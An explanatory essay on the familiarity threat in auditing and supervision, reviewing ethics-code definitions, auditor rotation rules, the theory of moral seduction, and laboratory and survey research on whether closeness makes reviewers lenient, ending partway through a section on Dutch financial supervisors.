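# Familiarity threat: does long closeness to the people being checked soften a reviewer's judgment?

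## What the familiarity threat is and how closeness could change a reviewer's judgment

A familiarity threat is the risk that a reviewer who works close to the people under review, or works with them for many years, becomes too sympathetic to judge them well. The term comes from accounting, where outside auditors examine a company's books for investors but are paid by the company. In other fields, the same concern is informally called "going native". It applies to bank supervisors with a desk at the bank, inspectors assigned to a single plant, and reporters who live with an army unit. It now also applies to employees of AI companies who assess the dangers of their own firm's models, and to the outside evaluators some of those companies have begun to let in.

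### The accountants' definition

A familiarity threat is the threat that, because of a long or close relationship with a client or employer, an accountant will be "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". This is the current wording, from the 2025 edition of the code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), on which professional bodies in many countries base their own rules. It appears in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), published by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA).

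The relationship can be either long or close under this wording, so a reviewer can be at risk after six intense months or after ten distant years. It can also be with an employer, so the definition includes in-house staff. The wording covers two different failings, since a reviewer may become too sympathetic to someone's interests out of loyalty or affection, or too accepting of their work without feeling either. For example, an auditor who has found a client's figures correct nine years running may stop testing them.

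The code has four other categories of threat. A self-interest threat arises from money or another personal stake, such as shares in the client. A self-review threat arises when accountants must rely on their own or a colleague's earlier work and may not evaluate it properly, as when a firm reports on a financial system it installed. An advocacy threat arises when accountants promote a client's or employer's position so far that their objectivity suffers, such as by lobbying for it. An intimidation threat arises from actual or perceived pressure, including a threat of dismissal over a disagreement.

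Long service usually creates more than one threat. Besides familiarity, the code's section on long association lists a self-interest threat, which comes from worrying about losing an old client or wanting to keep a close relationship with a senior manager. A study that finds long-serving auditors are lenient therefore does not by itself show that familiarity is the cause.

These threats endanger an auditor's independence, which the code divides into independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party, who need not be an accountant, would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had suffered. An auditor can have one without the other. Someone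 whose brother runs the client's finance department may be scrupulous, and someone with no visible tie may have stopped asking hard questions years ago. Outsiders can check only appearance, so the rules are based on what they can see, above all years of service. The code requires in-house accountants to be objective but not independent, because its independence standards apply only to outside firms that carry out audits, reviews and similar work.

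### Limits on years of service

For audits of listed companies and other "public interest entities", the code lets the partner who leads the audit, the partner who reviews its quality and other partners in key roles each serve at most seven years in total, including years on the same client at a previous firm. The lead partner must then stay away for five years, the quality reviewer for three and the others for two. IESBA's *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2018) gave countries whose own law set a shorter break for lead partners until December 2023 to move to five years. The code sets no fixed term for other clients. The audit firm weighs factors such as the auditor's seniority, how often the auditor and client have contact and how close their personal relationship is, and it may judge the threat to be smaller once a manager whom the auditor knew well has left.

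The code is stricter about staff whom an audit firm lends to a client. The loan must be short, and the staff may not take on management responsibilities. If the loan aligns the firm too closely with management's views, safeguards are often not available.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the lead partner to change every five years. The audit firm may stay, which Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) criticize in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. The European Union went further. Regulation 537/2014 requires public interest entities to change the firm itself, in principle after ten years, though member states may allow extensions. Australia has a limit of five years in any seven for listed companies, but it doesn't cover private ones. An ethics column by Susan Muldowney for the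 professional body CPA Australia discusses an auditor who has spent about eleven years with one manufacturing client and knows its executives very well. The advice is to rotate the partner anyway or, in a firm too small for that, at least the audit manager and senior staff.

The five-, seven- and ten-year rotation limits are precautions, not estimates of when an auditor's judgment starts to soften. Whether forced rotation improves audits is an empirical question.

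### From closeness to leniency

Softening means that a reviewer judges the same facts more leniently, whether or not the reviewer notices the change. Closeness could cause this in several ways.

The simplest way closeness could change a reviewer's judgment is through liking. People who share an office and its deadlines tend to become friendly, and a finding against a friend is harder to make than one against a stranger. People can also identify with a group without being friends with its members. Moore and colleagues cite the "minimal group" experiments, which showed how easily people form a group identity and begin to favor fellow members. They also cite Thompson (1995), in which a superficial affiliation with a partisan was enough to make people interpret ambiguous information in line with the partisan's interests. They argue that few things build a common identity faster than staff moving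 between the auditor and the client.

A reviewer may also feel obliged to return favors. On site, they depend on the hosts for prompt answers, introductions and a place to sit, and may come to feel they owe some leniency in exchange. Similarly, in medicine, Moore and colleagues cite evidence that gifts and sponsorship from drug companies bias doctors' clinical judgment, and note that doctors strenuously deny this.

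Habituation changes how a reviewer perceives irregularities. One that would startle a newcomer comes to seem a normal part of how the place runs once the reviewer has seen it many times without visible harm. This doesn't involve loyalty to anyone, and the same reviewer might judge unfamiliar irregularities as severely as ever.

A reviewer may also fear losing the relationship, which in the code's terms is closer to self-interest than to familiarity. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, according to studies that Moore and colleagues cite. Even where an audit firm could easily do without a client, the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping it. In-house reviewers depend on the relationship for their jobs. A reviewer who is lenient for this reason may notice the problem, know that it is serious, and still keep quiet.

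Rotation interrupts all of these routes at once. That is convenient for a regulator, but a researcher who sees audit quality change after a rotation cannot tell which route had been affecting the auditor's judgment.

### Moral seduction

Moore and colleagues combine several of these pressures in a theory they call moral seduction. They argue that deliberate corruption is the exception. Most professionals, in their view, do not notice how pressures to slant their conclusions gradually accumulate, and sincerely think outside worries about bias are overblown. Earlier economic models of auditing had instead treated independence as a choice between doing a thorough job and colluding with the client's managers.

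They illustrate the process with an auditor over four years. In the first year, the auditor doesn't challenge an accounting practice that the rules barely permit. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor, who now has last year's decision to justify, overlooks it. In the third, the auditor endorses accounting that clearly breaks the rules, because objecting would mean admitting two years of error, and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide what happened in earlier years. At each stage, honesty would bring an immediate and certain loss, including the disappointment of people the auditor works with every day, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and distant. People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one.

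The first two steps in the example are easy to imagine in an honest person. The last is a cover-up, which nobody carries out unknowingly, so the theory explains how an auditor gets into such a position better than it explains what the auditor does there. Familiarity is also not the only cause. In the second and third years, the auditor is driven by the need to defend their own earlier signature, which the code would class as self-review. A new partner from the same firm inherits that signature, which may be why Moore and colleagues prefer to rotate firms.

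If reviewers don't notice the drift, their own assurances are weak evidence that they are unbiased. An accounting official told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000 that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and Moore and colleagues think he was sincere and possibly wrong. They also wouldn't expect to find an email that proves the bias, since there was no corrupt intent to write down. But unbiased auditors would also deny bias and leave no such email, so only comparisons of judgments can distinguish them from biased ones. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) later made such comparisons in experiments, in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. Affiliation with an interested party swayed participants even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they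 believed what they said.

The 2006 paper is theoretical. It presents the step-by-step story as a hypothesis, and most of the psychology behind it concerns self-interest in people who had no years of acquaintance with anyone they judged. Nelson, a critic of the paper, argued that the public should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. That may well be right as policy, but it does not establish how large the drift is.

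### What a veteran learns

Closeness also gives a reviewer useful knowledge of a site, such as where the awkward records are, whose estimates run high, and which explanation contradicts the one from two years ago. The same paragraph of the code that warns against long association also describes an understanding of the client and its environment as "fundamental to audit quality". Defenders of close ties between auditors and clients have long made this argument, and Moore and colleagues accept that people with an interest in a matter often know the most about it.

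A definition from economics can put learning and leniency into one calculation. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market-assessed joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions. The other, by DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting, which is broader but does not separate discovering a problem from reporting it. "Market-assessed" refers to what investors believe. Without that qualifier, DeAngelo's definition gives the auditor's actual chance of discovering and reporting a breach, which is the chance of discovering it times the chance of reporting it once discovered.

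Long service can push these two chances in opposite directions, for related reasons. In another 1981 paper, summarized in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), DeAngelo assumed a learning curve, on which each further audit of the same client costs less. Firms competing for a new client will then bid below cost in the first year and earn the money back later through fees above cost. Those later earnings disappear if the client leaves, so the client gains bargaining power over its current auditor. What the auditor has learned about the client therefore also gives it something to lose. A large firm has a reason to resist, because if it gives in to one client and the public finds out, it may lose the others. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. The curve also concerns only cost, so an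 audit can get cheaper every year without finding anything more.

### Notice, judge serious, report

Between discovering something and reporting it lies a decision that DeAngelo's two terms leave out of sight. Reviewers first see an oddity, and then have to make up their minds whether it matters. With that step written in, the chance of catching a serious breach is

chance of noticing it × chance of judging it serious, once noticed × chance of reporting it, once judged serious.

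Learning should mainly raise the first figure, while habituation lowers the first and second. Liking, group identification and returned favors can most affect the second, where the facts are ambiguous. However, people also scrutinize unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and a friendly reviewer may look less hard to begin with. Fear of losing the relationship mainly affects the third.

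The figures in the following table are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Invented example | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the breach | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Judges it serious, once noticed | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Reports it, once judged serious | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Catches it (product of the three) | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Out of a hundred serious breaches, the newcomer notices 50 and lets 7 of them go, catching about 43. The veteran notices 70 and lets 23 go, catching about 47. The veteran is slightly better overall but has still softened, because a reviewer who noticed as many breaches as the veteran and kept the newcomer's standards would catch 60. Softening makes the veteran miss 13 of those, but learning to notice more breaches has more than made up for it.

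Total performance can therefore rise while judgment softens, and a flat average does not disprove softening. If the veteran reported only 61% of the breaches he or she noticed, the two reviewers would tie at 43, and a study that compared only their totals would find that tenure makes no difference. Most of the newcomer's misses are breaches that nobody saw, but many of the veteran's are breaches that the veteran saw and excused. A second reader with fresh standards could recover some of those from the veteran's notes, if the notes mention them. The code lists a review by someone outside the audit team among its safeguards against familiarity.

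The example includes only real, serious breaches. In actual files, newcomers also flag harmless oddities, and a veteran who lets those pass has learned from experience. Flagging less counts as softening only when the facts are the same, so a researcher needs either cases whose right answer is known or several reviewers who judge identical material.

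## Laboratory experiments on group loyalty, liking and returned favors

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give everyone identical material, often knows the right answer, and randomly assigns who has a tie to whom. If the people with a tie judge more leniently, the tie is the cause. Random assignment rules out a selection effect, a difference caused by who enters or stays in a relationship rather than by closeness itself. The experimenter can also vary a gift, a group label or a friendly chat while holding pay constant, which no regulator can do with real auditors. The drawback is that most of these ties last less than an hour.

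### Group labels

In minimal-group experiments, researchers sort strangers into groups by something trivial, such as a preference for one painter over another. Each participant then divides money or points between an anonymous member of their own group and an anonymous member of the other. On average, participants give somewhat more to their own group, even though they have no shared history and gain nothing personally.

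Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments on whether people give something up more readily for members of their own group than for outsiders. Overall they did, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If we picked one person dealing with their own group and another dealing with outsiders, the first would be more cooperative about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

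Favoritism toward fellow group members was stronger when members could affect each other's payoffs. The effect size (d) was 0.19 when one person handed out money and the recipient had no say, and 0.42 when each person's payoff depended on what both did. Favoritism was also stronger when both people knew that they shared a group. This pattern suggests that much of what looks like loyalty is an expectation that fellow members will return the help. An auditor needs prompt answers from a client's finance staff, and they need a clean opinion from the auditor, so the larger figure is probably more relevant to auditing.

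Balliet and colleagues also found that people favor insiders more than they punish outsiders. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found the same in a wider range of countries. An auditor can therefore favor a client without any ill will toward the investors harmed by the leniency.

These effects are modest and concern generosity, not judgment. Someone might give a fellow group member an extra dollar and still grade that person's exam fairly. This kind of favoritism is a premise of the familiarity threat, but it doesn't by itself show that a reviewer's judgment softens.

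### Repeated exposure

People tend to like something more after coming across it several times, even if nothing good came of the encounters. Robert Zajonc established this "mere exposure" effect in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence relating how often words occur to how people rate them, contact between people to their attraction to each other, and familiarity with music to liking for it. In the usual experiment, participants see some items more often than others and then rate them all.

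Liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures and then levels off. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 liking curves from 81 articles found that liking peaks and then declines for visual material, but not for sounds.

If reviewers responded to clients in this way, they would warm to them mostly in the first few meetings, and might cool toward them during a very long posting. Rules that limit years of service assume instead that the threat keeps growing. However, the curves plot repeated views of a picture or a word, often for seconds at a time, and nobody knows how to translate those views into years at a client. Some psychologists also think that exposure makes an item stand out from its surroundings, which intensifies feelings of any kind. If so, a reviewer who finds the client's managers irritating might find them more irritating over time.

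Participants in these experiments did not have to find fault with anything. The experiments also do not test habituation, because growing fond of a symbol is not the same as learning to overlook a violation.

### Gifts at a third party's expense

A favor can create an obligation. Malmendier and Schmidt cite Regan's 1971 experiment for the finding that many people comply with requests from someone who has done them a favor, even if they didn't ask for the favor and don't like the person.

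When a reviewer returns a favor, the loss also falls on someone else. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) reports an experiment on this situation with students in Munich. A decision maker chose one of two products for a client, knowing that the job was to serve the client's interest, and received a wage of 20 tokens whatever the choice. The products were lotteries with two equally likely payoffs, so the better one was usually easy to identify. In each of twenty rounds, one of the two producers could give the decision maker two tokens as a gift.

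The design removed the ordinary reasons for rewarding a giver. Producers decided on the gift before they saw the products, so a gift could not signal quality. The computer matched everyone with new, anonymous partners each round, and neither the producers nor the client learned which product the decision maker chose.

The table shows how often decision makers chose the product of the producer who was able to give.

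| That product's average payoff, compared with its rival | No gifts possible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 91.7% | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| Equal | 41.7% | 85.3% | 26.2% |
| 2 points worse | under 10% | 47.1% | almost never |
| 6 points worse | under 10% | 48.6% | almost never |
| All rounds | 34.2% | 67.9% | 21.2% |

The row for a six-point disadvantage is the most informative, because no rational buyer would want that product, whatever their taste for risk. Decision makers almost never chose it when gifts were impossible, but after a gift they bought it for the client nearly half the time. They also punished producers who could have given a gift and didn't, even when those producers had the better product. A host who stops offering customary small courtesies may therefore be penalized for it.

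In another version, the students bought for themselves. A gift still helped the giver when the products were close, but fewer than 5% chose the product that was six points worse. The students favored the giver much more when they were spending the client's money than when they were spending their own.

Unlike the auditors in the theory of moral seduction, these students were aware of the influence on them. They were paid for accuracy when asked how often they had chosen what their client would have preferred, and their average guess was 64.0%, against a true figure of 63.9%. They also understood that producers gave in order to influence them, and most admitted that it had worked. Of those who admitted it, 80% reported either warmer feelings toward the giver or a sense of obligation. The students thought other decision makers were swayed more than they were themselves. Malmendier and Schmidt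 compare this with a 2001 survey of medical residents, in which 39% thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing and 84% thought they affected other doctors'.

The percentages are based on only 24 decision makers in the main gift version and 12 in the version without gifts, though each made twenty choices. According to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), a summary for general readers, the published study by the same research team involved 740 undergraduates, compared with 356 in the 2012 paper, and small gifts again swayed choices.

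Repeated contact adds a further motive, since each side can expect future favors. Abbink and colleagues studied this in 2002 and 2004 with a "bribery game", which Malmendier and Schmidt summarize. One player could pay another, acting as an official, to take an action that harmed all the other participants. Repeated dealings between the same two players could sustain the arrangement, and rotating the officials significantly reduced it. These experiments support mandatory rotation as a way to break up corrupt bargains, but they don't show that it restores the judgment of a reviewer who never made such a bargain.

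### Taking a side, with pay for accuracy

In the bribery game and the gift experiment, participants had no reason to believe their own excuses. The 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues tested whether people who take a side come to believe in it. The first experiment used working auditors. The other two each used 112 paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties, recruited through newspaper advertisements and flyers in Pittsburgh.

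The volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents first advised their own side in a public report. They then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, after being told to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that figure.

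Sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen seller's agent would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen buyer's agent about 81% of the time. This effect is much larger than the favoritism in the group experiments, though the two measure different things.

These private estimates did not differ significantly with how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, others a share of their client's gains, and others hoped for further business from the client. Even agents on the flat fee, who could only lose money by being partisan, leaned toward their client's side. The hope of further business did appear to affect the public reports. Only 17% of those agents endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes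 they proposed pushed the price further in the client's favor. This result is less secure than the paper suggests, since the reported test statistic corresponds to a probability of about one in eleven that chance alone would produce such a gap.

The last experiment tested closeness directly. Some agents never met their clients, others sat next to them but only exchanged paperwork, and a third group spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns, families and hobbies. Everyone received the flat fee. The gap between the two sides reappeared, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, but the agents who had talked with their clients were not significantly more biased than the rest, as Moore and colleagues had predicted they would be.

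This result fits poorly with the familiarity threat. Having a client was enough to bias an agent, and a friendly conversation added no bias that the experiment could detect. But this is weak evidence that closeness is harmless. Anonymous agents leaned toward their side by $1.4 million on average, and agents who had the conversation leaned by $3.5 million. That is a sizable difference, but with fewer than twenty agents in each condition, the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. A few minutes of small talk also creates very little familiarity.

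One explanation for why the lean persists in private concerns memory. Someone who has just argued for a high price can easily recall the reasons for it but has to work to think of reasons against it. Moore and colleagues cite a 1995 study of self-serving judgments of fairness in bargaining, by Babcock, Loewenstein and others, for the related point that people who first take in facts from a partisan's position find it hard to reread them neutrally. If so, it matters when a reviewer learns whose side they are on, and a reviewer who examines the records before meeting management would have an advantage over one who hears management's account first.

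The other explanation is that the agents, who had all stated a partisan view in public, repeated it in private to avoid looking like hypocrites. Moore and colleagues accept that this is possible and argue that the pressure to be consistent would affect working professionals even more. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of having a client from the effect of having publicly supported one.

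### Protecting a friend

Both kinds of experiment use strangers. To study strong ties, psychologists have asked people about their existing friends and relatives. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants in all. In one scenario, a police officer asks whether you saw your friend steal a smartphone. People consistently expected to protect someone close to them who had done wrong, especially when the act was serious.

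These answers suggest that a reviewer would be more likely to protect a friend over a serious breach than a minor one, perhaps because the friend would face a harsher penalty. Such loyalty would affect whether the reviewer reports a breach, not whether they notice it or judge it serious, and the effect would be strongest for the worst breaches.

But people who protect a friend from the authorities may still disapprove of what the friend did. In five preregistered experiments with 2,170 participants, reported in *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026), people wanted authorities to punish someone close to them less than someone distant. They also said they would punish the close person more themselves, and they were more likely to confront that person directly. A reviewer who behaves like this would speak sharply to the plant manager in private and leave the matter out of the written report.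 The manager might fix the problem, but neither the report's readers nor the next reviewer would know it had existed.

Both sets of studies rely mostly on what participants said they would do, which is a weakness. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, makes this point about the ten studies and adds that the researchers suspect people underestimate how readily they would lie for someone they love. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond the West. *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (Baldwin, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes consistent protection of close others as a finding about people from Western cultures. A client is rarely a brother or a best friend, so these answers probably show the upper limit of how much closeness could affect a reviewer.

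### Why accuracy pay and disclosure often fail

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to correct a bias, but they can correct only the part they notice. Moore and colleagues asked the agents how far their role had shifted their private estimates. In the experiment that varied the fees, buyers' agents thought the shift was $0.13 million, while their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. Correcting fully for the bias they noticed would have closed about 3% of that gap. In the later experiment, it would have closed about a quarter of the gap for buyers' agents and nearly half for sellers' agents.

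Larger rewards might have helped, since $3 is not much, but the agents also couldn't tell when they were right. When offered a bet on their own accuracy in the later experiment, 57% took it, though only 25% had come close enough to win. A larger reward would make such agents try harder without showing them what to change.

In the gift experiment, by contrast, decision makers knew they were favoring the giver, so incentives could change what they did. When the client offered them a tenth of the profits, a gift no longer led them to buy the product that was six points worse. But only about a quarter of clients made the offer, and decision makers seemed to resent the others. When a client could have shared profits and didn't, decision makers who had received a gift bought the much worse product two-thirds of the time.

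Disclosure is the more common remedy, and it did little in Munich. Malmendier and Schmidt ran a version in which the client saw who had given a gift and which product the decision maker chose. Decision makers picked the giver's product 65% of the time, against 68% when the gift was secret. But only 12 decision makers took part in the disclosed version, and when the giver's product was six points worse, they chose it about half as often as the others did. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss. The client also had no way to respond, whereas a real client could fire the adviser, so the experiment tested only the effect of embarrassment. In the published version of *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) conclude only that disclosure and limits on the size of gifts "may be ineffective". They doubt size limits because a gift three times as large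 swayed decision makers less than the small one did.

Disclosure does even less to correct a bias that the reviewer doesn't notice, because a reviewer who sincerely believes in the verdict has nothing to be embarrassed about. Readers then have to make the correction themselves, but they learn only that a tie exists, not how far it moved the judgment. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of the research, notes that people find it hard to undo the effect of bad advice once they have heard it, and that disclosure can even make advisers feel free to slant what they say.

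Moore and colleagues give an example from 2004, when Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court declined to withdraw from a case against Vice President Dick Cheney. The two were old friends, and Cheney had recently taken him on the vice-presidential plane to a duck hunt. Scalia said the friendship and the flight would not influence him. He may have been right, but although these facts were public, neither he nor anyone else had a way to check.

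Changing how people think about the case has shown more promise than giving them a stronger motive. Weidman and colleagues found that participants became less protective of a friend when they considered the situation in the third person, as if it were happening to someone else. *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, attributes this to a more objective view of an emotional situation. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that people rely less on an arbitrary starting figure if they deliberately look for reasons it might be wrong. Both are small exercises on hypothetical or one-off questions, whereas a reviewer would have to repeat them for years.

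### From the laboratory to a real posting

Experiments on students and other volunteers could overstate or understate favoritism among professional reviewers. Reviewers have training, written standards and colleagues who read their files, all of which should restrain favoritism. But they may also be more confident in their own objectivity, and confidence did not predict accuracy among the agents in Pittsburgh.

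The short duration of the experiments is a larger limitation. A few minutes of conversation or one token gift probably has less effect on a reviewer than years of shared deadlines. But years also bring quarrels, broken promises and staff changes, which an hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce. The experiments cannot show whether bias grows steadily with tenure, levels off after the first month or reverses.

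Most participants were also anonymous and had no reputation to lose. Romano and colleagues found that concern for reputation raises cooperation with both insiders and outsiders, and they suggest that it may offset favoritism. But investors value an auditor's reputation for rigor, while the clients who hire auditors may value a reputation for being reasonable. Moore and colleagues regard the lack of any punishment for fraud as perhaps the most serious limitation of their experiments, but they doubt that a threat as remote as a lawsuit would cancel the bias.

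Participants in these experiments had nothing to learn about a site. Decision makers knew no more about the producers in the twentieth round than in the first, and agents could not use last year's visit to spot a false figure. Experiments like these can therefore detect leniency but not the growing skill that might outweigh it. Measuring both requires studying reviewers who have done the job for years.

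## Questionnaires and case exercises with working auditors and bank supervisors

Researchers have mostly studied experienced reviewers with questionnaires. Respondents report how long they have served, how attached they feel to the people they review and what they would do in a disputed case, and the researcher checks whether the answers are correlated. In a case exercise, working professionals judge a written file, and the researcher can randomly vary a detail. Most of this research examines whether long service makes reviewers feel part of the organization they review, and whether that feeling makes them lenient.

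### Measuring identification

Client identification is the degree to which reviewers see themselves as belonging with the organization they review. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, measured how strongly Dutch financial supervisors identified with the financial sector as a whole. They adapted six statements that Mael and Ashforth had used in 1992 to study alumni's ties to their old college. Supervisors rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed, for example, that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult or that they usually spoke of the sector as "we".

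Bamber and Iyer (2007) introduced a measure of auditors' identification with a client in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. Öhman and Svanberg (2015) used Bamber and Iyer's questions in a Swedish survey, reported in *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?* ("Does identification with clients affect auditors' independence?").

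Most respondents do not score high on identification with the people they check. The Dutch supervisors averaged 3.22 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and the Swedish auditors averaged 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the scores are normally distributed, about one in five of the supervisors and one in three of the auditors were above the midpoint. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015), the journal version of the Swedish study, concludes that auditors "tend to identify with their clients", which is a stronger claim than that average supports. Few reviewers seem to identify completely with those they check, at least by their own account, so researchers can only compare reviewers who identify somewhat more with reviewers who identify somewhat less.

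### Giving way in a dispute

Researchers test whether identification with a client is related to judgment by describing a disagreement over the accounts and asking auditors how readily they would accept the client's treatment. For example, a manufacturer might value a warehouse full of last year's model at full price, while the auditor thinks half is more accurate. Neither figure is plainly wrong, so auditors who read the same facts can disagree, and the researchers can check whether those who identify most with the client accept the full price most often.

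Bamber and Iyer received answers from 252 practicing auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to its preferred position, and more experienced auditors were less likely to. Öhman and Svanberg tested whether this held outside the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which had supplied most of the respondents in American research. They sent a questionnaire to 600 randomly chosen auditors at smaller Swedish firms and received 141 complete answers. Auditors who identified more with a client were again more likely to give in, and more experienced auditors were again somewhat less likely to.

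The Swedish auditors also reported how often they did five things that weaken an audit, such as skimming a client's documents or signing off work too early. They said these lapses were rare, with an average of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5, and skimming was the most common. Auditors who identified more with their clients reported more frequent lapses. Closeness may therefore affect what a reviewer notices as well as how they judge it, because an auditor who skims documents can miss things.

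Ortegren, Downen and Kim (2022), in *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action*, measured judgment and action separately in an experiment with senior auditors at the four largest firms. They measured skeptical judgment by combining the timing of the auditors' judgments, how likely the auditors thought an error in the accounts was, and how far the auditors trusted the client's explanations. They measured skeptical action by how likely the auditors were to propose a correction and how large it would be. Auditors who identified more with the client were less skeptical in judgment. Auditors who were more committed to their profession more consistently turned skepticism into a proposed correction.

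Pressure from a client can make auditors more lenient or stricter. Koch and Salterio gave highly experienced German auditors a case in which the client was negotiating a merger, according to an article from Queen's University's Smith School of Business. In one version, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the proposed corrections in light of the talks. In the other, they told the auditor to drop any further corrections and tied the auditor's future with the client to a successful merger. Auditors with more affinity for managing client relationships proposed smaller corrections. Stronger pressure also led to smaller corrections, up to a point, but a Newswise release reports that auditors who felt it compromised their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger ones. A blunt demand may therefore do less harm than a friendly request, because the auditor recognizes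 it as a threat.

Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden about "transformational" leadership, the kind that inspires people to adopt a leader's goals. Auditors who saw more of it in their clients' managers were less objective, and identification with the client explained only part of the difference.

### Identifying with a client nobody has met before

Surveys leave open whether auditors give way because they identify with a client or come to identify with it after giving way. The latter would fit the theory of moral seduction. *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015) addressed this with two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client, and so no time to form friendships, build up favors or get used to it. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values,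 agreed more with the accounting treatment it preferred.

Bauer concludes that rotation may do less than regulators hope, since a new auditor can quickly come to identify with a client. If so, comparisons of long-serving reviewers with new ones are also harder to interpret, because both groups may already lean toward the client. Finding no difference between them would not rule out that both are lenient.

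The effect may depend on how ambiguous the facts are. In his University of Waterloo thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors an ambiguous case in one experiment and a clear one in another. Identifying with the client swayed judgments in the ambiguous case, but the results for the clear one were inconclusive. This would fit the idea that closeness affects how auditors interpret doubtful facts, but it does not show that closeness has no effect in clear cases.

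Bauer's auditors may also have had a defensible reason to agree, since people who share a company's values may reasonably expect its managers to be honest and so give more weight to their explanations. An outsider would still call this softening because the facts of the case were the same, but it is a different failing from loyalty.

### Reviewers on the payroll

Internal auditors check their own employer's controls, which are procedures that prevent error and fraud, such as requiring two signatures on a payment. Employees usually identify with their employer, so we might expect internal auditors to be more lenient than outside auditors.

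Identifying with a company could make external auditors more lenient but internal auditors stricter. An employee who shares in the company's fortunes wants a weak control fixed, and a critical internal report embarrasses the company much less than a public one. *The effects of employer and client identification* (Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell, 2012) compared how internal and external auditors evaluate control deficiencies.

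Herda and Lavelle's study of external auditors, *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, offers some support for the idea that attachment can make a reviewer stricter. They distinguished identification with a client from commitment, which they defined as feeling responsible for the client and dedicated to it while remaining separate from it. Auditors were less objective the more they identified with a client, but more objective the more committed they were. An auditor who cares about a client may think that it needs to hear bad news. If so, the dangerous part of closeness is losing the sense of being separate, and a rule that only reduces contact could also discourage the useful kind of attachment.

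Internal auditors do not seem immune, however. *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments* (Burt and Libby, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with internal auditors. The results supported the prediction that reminding internal auditors of their professional identity would make those who identified strongly with their employer rate control problems as more serious. This suggests that, without the reminder, these auditors were not as strict as they could have been.

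### Dutch financial supervisors

Bank supervisors face a related problem, although the firms they oversee don't pay them. Veltrop and de Haan sent an anonymous questionnaire to all the supervisory staff of two Dutch authorities and analyzed 254 responses. De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, while the Autoriteit Financiële Markten supervises their conduct. The central bank employed both researchers and published the paper, though the views in it are their own.

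About half of the supervisors at the Dutch authorities come from the financial industry, and respondents had spent an average of 4.9 years there before joining. The study mainly measures tenure by these earlier years, so it concerns attachment formed before joining more than attachment formed on the job. Respondents who had spent longer in the industry identified with it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

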